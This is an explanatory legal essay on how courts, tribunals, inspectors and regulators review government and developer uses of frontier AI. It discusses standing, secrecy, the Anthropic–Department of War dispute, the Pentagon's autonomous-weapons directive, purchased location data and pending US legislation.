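# Judicial and independent review of government and developer use of frontier AI

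## What it means to review the use of AI against the law

Governments use artificial intelligence to sort visa applications, flag suspected benefit fraud and analyse intelligence. The companies that build the most capable AI systems also use them to write software and run research. The law limits some of these uses, so somebody must be able to make a binding decision about whether a government or company has broken it. Courts do most of this work for government uses, through a procedure called judicial review, but inspectors, regulators and auditors do part of it.

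Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the group changes as new models arrive. A developer, or laboratory, is a company that trains these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The part of government that uses them is nearly always the executive, the branch that carries out the law. It consists of the president or ministers and the departments, armed forces and agencies under them.

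### Lawful and wise

In judicial review, a court decides whether a public body acted within the law. The Legal Action Group, a British legal charity, explains that English procedural rules define it as a claim to "review the lawfulness" of legislation, or of what a body did or failed to do in a public function. The judge does not ask whether the decision was right. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review*, an official guide for England and Wales, the court will not replace the public body's decision with one it prefers, and the body may make the same decision again if it does so lawfully.

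In the United States, the main route to judicial review is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). Under the APA, judges check whether an agency stayed within the powers Congress gave it, followed the required procedure, and reasonably explained its decision (Congressional Research Service, *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action*, 2025).

In a hypothetical case, a welfare agency gives a language model access to its files and lets the model stop any payment that looks like an error. The statute that created the benefit allows the agency to stop a payment only after it has warned the recipient and a caseworker has decided that the recipient no longer qualifies. In the first year, 3% of the model's stops turn out to be mistakes. Caseworkers used to get 5% wrong and took months longer.

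If a statute requires an agency to warn recipients and have a caseworker decide before it stops their payments, letting a model stop payments without either step is unlawful. A minister could still defend the scheme as good policy, and might well be right, but a judge who rules it unlawful expresses no opinion on the quality of the model. If the statute instead allowed the agency to stop payments automatically and hear appeals afterwards, a court might uphold the scheme even if the model were worse, with an error rate of eight percent, and many people thought the scheme foolish.

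The line is a little blurred in practice. US courts also set aside decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", so an agency that had never checked the model's error rate could lose even under the more generous statute. But the judge would be reviewing the agency's reasoning, so an agency with a mediocre model and a tolerable explanation for using it has a fair chance of passing.

### Which limits a court can enforce

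The duty to warn the recipient is a limit set by statute, and a person whose payment the agency stopped can ask a court to enforce it. Under the APA, anyone who suffers a "legal wrong" or is "adversely affected or aggrieved" by the agency's action can sue. Judges have worked out what those words mean case by case, according to *Judicial Review of Agency Action* from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies how other agencies work. The APA has gaps that matter for AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, it does not cover the President, military authorities in the field or in time of war, or decisions the law commits to an agency's discretion. Congress could therefore pass a strict limit on battlefield AI that nobody could enforce under the APA.

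Suppose next that the agency's staff manual tells employees to check every tenth payment that the model stops. This is an internal policy, which the agency can rewrite. US courts sometimes hold an agency to its own rules, especially rules that protect individuals, but they treat most manuals as a matter of management. English courts are stricter and expect a public body to follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to. Much of what governments have set out about military AI is also internal policy, including the Pentagon's directive on human judgment over autonomous weapons.

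If a developer's contract forbids an agency to use the model for final decisions on benefits and the agency does so anyway, the developer can claim breach of contract. In the United States, the Tucker Act allows contract claims against the government. The person receiving benefits normally cannot bring such a claim because they are not a party to the contract.

The best-known dispute over such terms involves Anthropic and the US Department of War, the current name of the Defense Department. Anthropic refused to let the department use its Claude model for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the department demanded "all lawful use", as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* recounts. The government then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier's products endanger government systems, which allows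 their exclusion from contracts. (Two federal courts have since ruled in opposite directions, each under a different statute.)

The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* reports that an early government court filing quoted a statement that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". If such surveillance is already illegal, Anthropic's contract term on surveillance added little to what statutes prohibited, but it would still have given Anthropic grounds to object. A person under secret surveillance may never find out and so may never sue, whereas a supplier has its own claim under the contract and some chance of noticing a breach.

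A developer may voluntarily pledge in public that its models will never take the final decision on anyone's benefits, but a court usually cannot enforce that pledge. If the developer breaks it, a consumer protection authority might treat the pledge as deceiving customers. A legislature might also later write the pledge into a statute, which would make it a statutory limit like any other.

Judicial review in the strict sense applies only to public bodies. Cases about whether a developer has broken the law usually come to court because a regulator or prosecutor brings them, or because someone the developer harmed sues.

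### Who does the reviewing

An ordinary court hears every kind of dispute and has no special access to secrets. Some countries have added special courts for sensitive work. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, for instance, rules in secret on government surveillance requests and mostly hears only the government's side. A tribunal hears one type of dispute, often with expert members. Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission hears appeals against deportation on security grounds. It can exclude the appellant from part of the hearing, during which a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate represents them.

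Other reviewers are not judges. An inspector general is a watchdog inside a US department, a regulator enforces a particular body of law, and a private auditor is an outside organisation that examines a developer's compliance. The table gives the usual position, but every row has exceptions.

| Reviewing body | Who starts the review | What it can see | Does its finding bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary court | A person with an injury (US) or a sufficient interest (England) | In the US, mainly the documents the agency had when it decided; the government may withhold secrets | Yes, subject to appeal |
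| Special court | Often the government, when it asks for permission | Classified material, mostly from the government | Yes |
| Tribunal | The person whom the decision affects | Open evidence and, in security cases, secret evidence | Yes, subject to appeal |
| Inspector general | The inspector, often after a complaint | Most of the department's records and staff | No; it recommends |
| Regulator | The regulator, alone or after a complaint | Whatever its statute lets it demand | Usually, though a court can overturn it |
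| Private auditor | The developer, or a law that requires an audit | Whatever the developer or the law opens to it | Not by itself |

Each body in the table has a weakness. An ordinary court can give orders, but only after an injured person brings a case, and that person may not know that a model was involved. An inspector general needs no claimant and can read most of what the department holds, but can only make recommendations. The British commission comes closest to offering complete review, since the affected person starts the case, the commission hears the secret evidence, and its decision is binding. But Parliament gave it only a narrow set of appeals, none of which is about AI as such.

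### The steps of a review

Reviews follow much the same order whatever the subject. Going by the list in ACUS's *Judicial Review*, a US review statute typically sets out who may sue, when and in which court, what record and standard the judge will use, and what relief is available. The welfare recipient in the invented case would go through these steps roughly as follows.

Her lawyer first has to find a rule with legal force that the agency broke. That is easy in her case, but with AI it often isn't, because legislators wrote most statutes before anyone had AI models in mind.

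She must then get the case into court. A US claimant needs standing, which means a concrete injury of her own that the agency caused and that a ruling would probably cure. The recipient meets this test, but a neighbour who simply dislikes the government's use of algorithms would not. English courts apply a looser test and also hear cases from organisations with a sufficient interest in the matter, as the Public Law Project (2019), a British legal charity, explains. In the US, she must also challenge a specific, final decision, so she can contest the stopping of her payment but cannot ask a judge to reform the agency's whole AI programme. If the agency stops using the model during the case, the court may dismiss the case as moot once it is satisfied that the agency will not start again.

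A US court reviewing an agency's decision largely limits the evidence it considers to the administrative record, the documents the agency had when it made the decision. A thin record can hurt the government. In Anthropic's case, the judge described the record as "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A thin record can also hurt the claimant if it contains the model's answer but nothing about how the model arrived at it.

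The judge must also decide how much deference to give the agency, that is, how much weight to give the executive's own reading of the law or the facts. Courts tend to give some deference to welfare officials who describe how their system works, and much more to generals and ministers who speak about national security.

The last step is the remedy, which the court orders and someone in the agency must carry out. Under the APA, a court can order an agency to do what it has unlawfully failed to do, or "set aside" an unlawful decision (known in the US as vacatur). It cannot award damages under that statute, so the recipient may win back her payments but get no compensation for being evicted after they stopped. In England, according to the Public Law Project, the judgment also sets out the law for all similar public bodies.

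### Who should decide

Lawyers disagree about which body should do this work, and the disagreement is sharpest where the use of AI touches national security.

One camp holds that the ordinary courts can already do this kind of review. In March 2026, 149 former state and federal judges argued this in a brief supporting Anthropic before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. They wrote that a claim of national security "does not displace the ordinary rules of statutory construction and judicial review", as quoted in MLex's *US judges back Anthropic in challenge to risk designation* (2026). They added that judges' duty to keep the executive within its powers "does not go away" when officials invoke a security statute, as quoted in Above the Law's *Former Judges Practically Begging D.C. Circuit To Do The Right Thing* (2026). Their lawyers at Gibson Dunn (2026) said there is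 no national security exception. On this account, a judge can read a statute and check whether officials did what it required without understanding how a model works or guessing whether a supplier is dangerous. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, one of the statutes at issue requires the department to take internal advice, give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, make specified findings in writing and notify Congress before it excludes a supplier.

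Others think that security decisions belong to an executive that answers to voters. Justice Jackson (1948) gave the classic American statement of this view in *Chicago & Southern Air Lines v. Waterman S.S. Corp*, a dispute over overseas air routes that the President had approved. He reasoned that courts do not have the President's secret intelligence, and that even with full disclosure they would face political choices that "involve large elements of prophecy". Four justices dissented. In Britain, Lord Hoffmann made the democratic case in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, in a postscript he added to his opinion in the Rehman deportation case after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argued that if people are to bear the consequences of such decisions, they must have elected those who make them and be able to remove them.

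The D.C. Circuit applied the same worry to AI in April 2026, when it refused to suspend one of the measures against Anthropic and warned of "judicial management" of the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* added that private companies should not dictate the terms of war to the government. That argument applies more to companies than to courts, since a judge who enforces a statute is applying terms that Congress chose.

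Some people accept that ordinary judges cannot properly see or assess the material, but still refuse to leave the matter to ministers. They want a specialised body with access to secret material and its own technical staff. Those staff could examine a system's logs and rerun the model to find out whether a caseworker really decided anything, which a judge with a paper file would struggle to do.

Britain's immigration commission is a working precedent for giving reviewers access to secret material, though not for giving them technical staff. Parliament had denied a proper appeal to people facing deportation on security grounds because it thought secrecy made one impossible. The European Court of Human Rights rejected that reasoning in 1996 and pointed to Canada, where security-cleared advocates could cross-examine witnesses in the appellant's absence. Parliament created the commission in response.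 The commission later ruled for Mr Rehman after finding the allegations against him unproved, but the Court of Appeal overturned the decision and the House of Lords agreed with the Court of Appeal. Lord Hoffmann wrote that the Home Secretary had advice from people who dealt with security every day, which the commission "despite its specialist membership, cannot match".

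## Identifying the legal limit on a government's use of AI

Any body that reviews a government's use of AI needs a legal rule to judge it against. In the hypothetical welfare case, that rule was easy to find in the statute that created the benefit. Rules for military and intelligence uses are harder to find because few statutes on those subjects mention AI, and many of the limits officials cite are policy rather than law.

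Four questions help to sort the candidates:

- Is it binding law? A constitution, a statute or a regulation made under a statute binds the executive until someone with the power to change it does so. An agency can usually rewrite its own policy whenever it likes.
- Whom does it bind? A rule for the Defense Department does not reach the CIA, and a rule for government may not reach the company that sells to it.
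- Can facts establish a breach? "No judge issued a warrant" is a fact that a reviewer can check. "The level of human judgment was not appropriate" is mostly an opinion.
- What follows from a breach? The answer may be a prison sentence, a court order, a stern letter from a committee chairman or nothing.

The table applies these questions to the main limits on surveillance and weapons. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 governs wiretapping and similar surveillance for intelligence purposes inside the United States.

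| Limit | Binding law? | Whom it binds | Can facts establish a breach? | What follows from a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment (unreasonable searches and seizures) | Yes, the Constitution | Federal, state and local government | Yes for an ordinary search without a warrant; doubtful for purchased data | A court can exclude evidence from a trial or order officials to stop; damages from federal officers are rare |
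| FISA | Yes, a statute | Anyone who conducts electronic surveillance with official authority | Usually, since legal authority either covered the interception or did not, but the facts are secret | Criminal penalties, civil suits, exclusion of evidence |
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons (2023 text) | No, department policy | The Defense Department only | A missing approval, yes; poor human judgment, hardly | Internal correction or discipline |
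| US defence authorisation acts for fiscal 2024 and 2025 | Yes, statutes, though the AI provisions mostly require reports | The Defense Department | Yes, a report is either late or not | Pressure from Congress |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Yes, an EU regulation | Companies and public authorities, except for purely military, defence or national security uses | Often, though police have exceptions | Orders and fines; each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined |

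The defence acts take up little of the table because Congress has so far asked mainly for information. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the department to tell the defence committees when it changes Directive 3000.09, and the act for fiscal 2025 requires regular reports on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The 2025 act also includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Even in a statute, a statement of policy gives a judge very little to enforce.

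### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to make it possible for commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. It does not require a human to approve each strike. The department may build an autonomous weapon, which can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once activated, if the required officials approve it. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office in charge of the policy, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

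Suppose the department fields a drone that picks out and attacks vehicles by itself. Three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before it goes into service. They must verify, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that testers have tried it under realistic conditions. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including human-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against a sudden mass of incoming missiles. A reviewer with the file could check in an afternoon whether the approvals exist.

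Frontier models would make even this part harder. The drone needs new approval if an update changes its algorithms so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. In the AI strategy that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January, the Department of War (2026) set a goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. If one of those models ever chose a weapon's targets, every update would raise the question of whether the weapon needed approval again.

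It is much harder for a reviewer to decide whether the level of human judgment was "appropriate". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive's classification of weapons by their degree of autonomy is also disputed, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for updating it.

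The directive also leaves out cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. A language model that uses intelligence reports to rank targets for a planner is arguably not a weapon system, even though it may affect who is killed more than the missile's guidance software does. According to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or the police and border agencies.

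The directive is also easy to waive or change. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Hegseth's January strategy created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements", a category that on its face includes the whole directive. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump gave the department 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and ordered a further review every year. A reviewer would therefore first have to establish which text applied on the day the weapon was used.

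Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth a week after the President's order. Gallego (2026) worried that a quick rewrite might shorten testing or leave commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment, and he asked what the department would do about those risks.

The department had already rewritten its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas in current practice a human initiates them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may well be accurate now, but an official's description of current practice does not bind anyone in the future. The doctrine is unclassified, but the only public edition dates from 2018, so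 an outside reviewer could not check current practice against the current text.

The law of war, which consists of treaties such as the Geneva Conventions and long-established custom, is binding even when software chooses the target. It requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. But it has no specific rule that a human must make the final decision, and it is enforced mainly through the military's own lawyers and courts-martial.

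### "Any lawful use"

Until this year, a supplier's contract could prohibit uses that statutes permitted. Hegseth's January strategy was meant to end that. He told the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July, and wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Under such a clause, the law is the only limit on how the department may use a model. The clause adds little when a statute already forbids a use, but it means the supplier has agreed in advance to any use that no law covers.

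Trump's June memorandum extended the idea to the intelligence agencies. It also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block or disable an AI system the government depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year.

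The memorandum also revoked its 2024 predecessor, issued by President Biden, and the accompanying guidance. That guidance had listed prohibited uses of AI, including tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights. Removing the list required only the president's signature. The new memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" without specifying which surveillance is unlawful. A closing clause states that the memorandum creates no right enforceable against the government. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the memorandum's promises on rights and privacy as lip service.

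Public law (the Constitution, statutes and treaties) is now the main outside limit on the government's use of AI. Most people who work under internal policy presumably follow it, but the executive can waive or replace it. A supplier that has signed an "any lawful use" clause has no separate ground for objecting to a lawful use.

The department defends this arrangement on democratic grounds. Voters elect the President and Congress, but not software companies. If suppliers set the limits, what the armed forces may do would depend on which company won the contract, and could change with that company's management. Hegseth made the point more bluntly at a meeting with Anthropic in February, where, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he said that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power over" it.

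Anthropic accepts a fair amount of this. In Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), its lawyers wrote that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. (The litigation that followed was about how the government punished the company for refusing its terms.)

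The lost protection was also weaker than the dispute over it might suggest, because Anthropic could not technically enforce its two restrictions or directly see how the department used Claude. It relied on a promise that it could hardly check, though such a promise may still make an official's lawyer more cautious.

Critics reply that a "lawful" use standard protects people only as far as existing law does. Amodei made this argument in his emails to the department, writing that AI allows new kinds of surveillance of Americans and that legislators did not design current laws to deal with them. He also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

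Elected government should set the limits on government use of AI, and it's hard to see a good argument for leaving them permanently to a supplier's terms of service. But that principle only settles a dispute where elected government has set limits, and it has set very few on purchased data.

### Data that anyone can buy

A hypothetical example shows where the law applies and where it does not. A US intelligence agency buys a year of phone location records on 20 million people, most of them Americans, and uses a language model to work out who they are and what they do.

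A weather app records a phone's location, and the app's owner sells the records to a data broker, a company that trades in personal information. The United States has no general federal privacy statute covering such sales, though some states have their own statutes. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection regulator, can act if the app deceived its users. But if the small print disclosed the sale, it will often be legal under federal law.

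Next the agency buys the records. If it had demanded them from the phone company, the Fourth Amendment would have applied. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. The government had relied on earlier rulings that people lose constitutional protection for information they give a business, such as bank records and the numbers they dial.

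*Carpenter* concerned data obtained by legal compulsion, and the Court did not consider purchases. It also expressly left aside collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the ruling as requiring a warrant to buy data on the open market. The argument for that reading is that the government should be able to buy what an advertiser or a foreign spy can buy. The argument against it is that a person's movements are just as private when an agency buys the data as when it compels disclosure, and that the users of a weather app did not knowingly offer their movements to the intelligence services. If a court accepted the argument against, the purchase would count as a search, and the agency would need a warrant or a recognised exception.

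Statutes also leave open whether the government may buy personal data. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it allows them to give many of those records to private buyers, and a broker that is not a communications provider can sell them to the government. FISA mostly covers using a device to intercept communications or monitor people, and an agency that buys data normally does neither. The Defense Department's intelligence manual treats information that the public can buy as "publicly available" and places conditions on collecting it, but the manual is policy, not statute.

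The records identify each phone by an advertising number and contain no names, so the agency has the model match each phone's overnight location to an address, and each address to voter rolls, property records and social media. AI changes this step most. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each of a million people would need about 83 working years, so the amount of work involved used to protect most people better than any statute did. No federal statute squarely forbids an agency to combine records that it lawfully holds in order to identify people.

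The Privacy Act of 1974 applies to some government uses of AI. An agency that keeps files it retrieves by name must generally publish a notice that those files exist. It may not keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights unless a statute or the person concerned authorises it, or the records fall within the scope of an authorised law enforcement activity. But agencies can exempt many intelligence and police files from other parts of the Act.

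A claimant's best constitutional argument at this point rests on what the data reveal when combined. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's use of aircraft to photograph the whole city, because police could deduce individuals' movements from images in which each person was only a dot. A judge could extend that reasoning to a model that identifies millions of people from purchased data points. But Baltimore had commissioned its own photographs, and a judge could just as easily confine the ruling to data the government gathers itself.

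Now suppose an official asks the model which people on the list attend a particular mosque, or went to two or more protests. The answer is an inference, and no general federal statute regulates inferences as such. The constitutional guarantees of free speech, religion and equal treatment would apply if the official chose people for their beliefs, and the Privacy Act's rule on First Amendment records might also apply. To prove a breach, a reviewer would need the query and some evidence of why the official ran it.

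Familiar legal protections apply again when the agency acts on the answer. Police need probable cause to arrest someone, and intelligence officers generally need a court order to wiretap an American at home. If the government stops the person's benefits or bars her from flying, she may be entitled to notice and a chance to reply. If it only keeps her name on a list and watches her, those protections might never apply.

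In an early court filing in the Anthropic case, the government offered assurance by quoting a statement that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. That is broadly right for wiretapping a whole city without court orders. But the agency in the example only bought and analysed data, and the most a careful lawyer could say is that a court might find this illegal.

### The European exclusion

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to naming the practices that worry Anthropic. Since February 2025 it has prohibited, among other things, certain kinds of social scoring, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV, and predicting from a profile alone that a person will commit a crime. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person, and under conditions that include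 prior authorisation except in urgent cases.

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the responsibility of each member state, and the governments that negotiated the Act were unwilling to give up that responsibility in a product safety law.

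The AI Act's national security exclusion covers only systems used "exclusively" for such purposes. If an intelligence service lends its facial recognition system to the police for ordinary criminal investigations, the Act applies to that use. A government that labels a police system "national security" would have to defend the label, and a court could examine how officers used the system. Other laws still apply to excluded systems. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exemption for national security, and the European Court of Human Rights has found violations in the bulk interception regimes of Britain and Sweden. The court decides such cases under a broad right to privacy, so a claimant has to argue about necessity and safeguards and cannot rely on a specific ban like those in the AI Act.

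### Bills in Congress

Congress could fill some of the American gaps through the annual defence authorisation act. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version for fiscal 2027 that would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, including its review process and the phrase about appropriate human judgment. Liang describes the bill as largely supportive of autonomous weapons, and the committee wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

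The Senate text would make "appropriate" more specific. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system and stop it, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A reviewer could check whether a system met these requirements. The department would also have to keep a central record of failures and near misses. One provision would set a very clear limit by banning the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But the bill also requires systems to comply with department policy, so the department could change part of the statutory duty by changing its policy.

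The House committee's version leaves much more to the Pentagon's discretion. It would require the department to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, with less detail about what the updated directive must say. If that version were enacted, the department would have a statutory duty to revise its policy, but the limits themselves would probably remain department policy rather than law.

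Neither approach does much about the agency with its 20 million phones. The Senate text, which came largely from a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival proposals from other Democratic senators. Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin, Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly introduced bills on military AI around the same time. Gillibrand's would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, a provision the committee left out.

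An earlier bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying records that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended. Even this bill would not have regulated how an agency used AI on records it already held.

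The defence bills will expire if they do not become law by 3 January 2027. The full House passed its version on 22 July 2026 by 216 votes to 212, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing published by the law firm Greenberg Traurig on 17 November. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own version on 14 July and had not returned to it by the date of the briefing, when committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If the bills expire, drafting will start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses, where Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee.

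## Bringing the case and obtaining the evidence

A government can break a clear statutory limit without a court ever ruling on the breach. The claimant first has to show that she may sue, that courts review this kind of decision, and that she has chosen the right court. Then she needs evidence, which the government usually holds. Most of these rules are decades older than AI, and they are hardest to satisfy when the use of AI is secret.

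### Who may sue

In July 2008 Congress gave US intelligence agencies the power to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without showing a judge probable cause against each target. A group of American lawyers, human rights organisations and media organisations sued the same day. They argued that their work required them to phone and email likely targets, so the government would sooner or later intercept their communications too. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the group had no standing to sue.

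A claimant who fears a future injury must show that the injury is "certainly impending". Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, found that the group's argument relied on five guesses: that the government would target their foreign contacts, that it would use the new power rather than an older one, that the secret surveillance court would approve, that the interception would work, and that it would capture the group's own calls. The group had no specific facts to support these guesses. Nor could it rely on the cost of precautions such as travelling to meet people in person, because claimants could then meet a lower standard "for the price of a plane ticket", as an appeals judge had put it.

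The second guess causes particular trouble with AI. Even if a woman could prove that an agency had read her emails, she would still have to link this to the programme she was challenging. If she objects to a language model that picks out suspects, she needs some evidence that the model picked her, since the agency might equally have acted on a neighbour's tip.

Alito said the test for standing should be strict because courts exist to settle disputes between parties and a looser test would give judges more power over the other branches. He also rejected a suggestion that the government could tell a judge in private whether it was intercepting the group's communications. He reasoned that a terrorist could then file a lawsuit to find out whether he was under surveillance, because the judge's decision to continue or dismiss the case would reveal the answer.

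Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the interception was about as likely as most events that common sense tells people to expect. The leaks from Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, began less than four months later. They reportedly showed that the government had required telecommunications companies to hand over data (Congressional Research Service, 2013). One leaked court order covered customers of Verizon, a phone company. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer, so it sued over the phone records programme, and in 2015 a federal appeals court accepted its standing and ruled the programme unlawful. Its access to the court depended on the leak, without which it would have had only a suspicion.

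The majority in *Clapper* had answered that others could still bring the issue to court, including defendants whom prosecutors must notify when using the intercepts as evidence. It later emerged that prosecutors had not been giving that notice.

Even people who can prove they were mislabeled sometimes lack standing to claim damages. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit agency TransUnion had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses had standing to claim damages, but the other 6,332 did not, because their false alerts had stayed in the company's files. By the same reasoning, a person whom an intelligence agency's model labels an extremist may have no claim for damages until the agency shares the label or acts on it.

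In Britain, by contrast, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints from people who think a public body has spied on them unlawfully. A complainant does not have to prove that anyone watched her, only that her personal situation potentially puts her at risk of being watched. The agencies must by law give the tribunal any documents it requires, so it can examine the evidence itself. The earlier tribunal on which Parliament modelled this one never upheld a complaint, according to Computer Weekly's *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal explained*.

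A complainant who loses in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal learns only that it has made no determination in her favour. The answer is the same whether the agencies watched her lawfully or never watched her. In the tribunal's *Belhadj and Security Service*, the judge quoted the minister's explanation to Parliament that if losing complainants received reasons, people could complain merely to find out whether they were under surveillance. The agencies made a similar objection in the tribunal's *Human Rights Watch & Ors v SoS for the Foreign & Commonwealth Office*, arguing that the real purpose of the claims was to reveal what the agencies knew.

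This secrecy follows from the British government's policy to "neither confirm nor deny" such matters. JUSTICE (2018), a British law reform charity, recounts the case of a man who had publicly denied being an undercover agent in Northern Ireland. A minister would neither confirm nor deny the allegation, and the man challenged the refusal in court and lost.

A uniform answer deals with most of Alito's worry about the terrorist, though a complainant who wins learns that they were under surveillance. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal can also hold public hearings on assumed facts, in which both sides argue whether a programme would be lawful if it existed. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights credited the tribunal with an important role in explaining how secret surveillance regimes operate. No US court offers a member of the public anything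 similar.

### What a court will review

A claimant with standing still needs a final decision to challenge. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a decision is final when the agency has finished deciding and the result has legal consequences. A risk score that a caseworker reads before ruling on a disability claim is normally only a step towards a decision, so the claimant has to wait for the claim to be refused and challenge the score when contesting the refusal.

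It can be hard to identify the decision under review. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, live-blogged a 30 July hearing in the company's California case. By his account, the government's lawyer argued that the court should consider only one of Hegseth's acts, his formal letter of 3 March. On 27 February Hegseth had posted on social media that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic, but the lawyer conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to go that far. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the post was still on public view.

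Courts also decline to review some decisions because Congress left them to the agency's discretion. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for executions. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce unless the statute specifies when the agency must act. The Court reasoned that an agency has to decide how to use its limited staff, and that it does not coerce anyone by declining to act. Someone whose location data a broker has sold therefore has little chance of getting a court to make the Federal Trade Commission pursue the broker.

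National security statutes often leave decisions entirely to an official. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the law allowed the director of the CIA to dismiss an employee whenever he thought it "necessary or advisable", and the Supreme Court held that those words gave courts no standard for reviewing a dismissal. But the Court allowed the employee, whom the agency had dismissed after he disclosed that he was gay, to argue that the dismissal violated the Constitution. A claimant who objects to surveillance should therefore plead the Fourth Amendment.

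Judges are most reluctant to intervene when the government decides whom to kill. In 2010 Nasser al-Aulaqi asked a federal court in Washington to stop the government from killing his son Anwar, an American citizen in Yemen whom officials described as a leader of al-Qaeda there. Judge John Bates dismissed the case, and a drone strike killed Anwar the following year. Although Bates called his conclusion "somewhat unsettling", he ruled that the father could not sue on his son's behalf and that the threat Anwar posed was a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches.

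Defenders of this rule usually argue that a judge has no legal standard for deciding whether a strike was necessary. Judge Janice Rogers Brown accepted that argument in 2017, when she wrote the D.C. Circuit's decision dismissing a suit over a strike that killed two Yemeni men. She also called congressional oversight, the supposed alternative, "a joke" in a separate opinion.

One drone case involved a system close to AI. Leaked slides from the National Security Agency described SKYNET, a program that searched phone records for people who travelled and made calls like al-Qaeda couriers. It had picked out Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job included interviewing such people. Zaidan sued because he feared he was on a US kill list. In 2018 Judge Rosemary Collyer dismissed his claim for lack of standing. He had evidence that an algorithm had flagged him, but she thought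 it was speculation to link the flag to a kill list.

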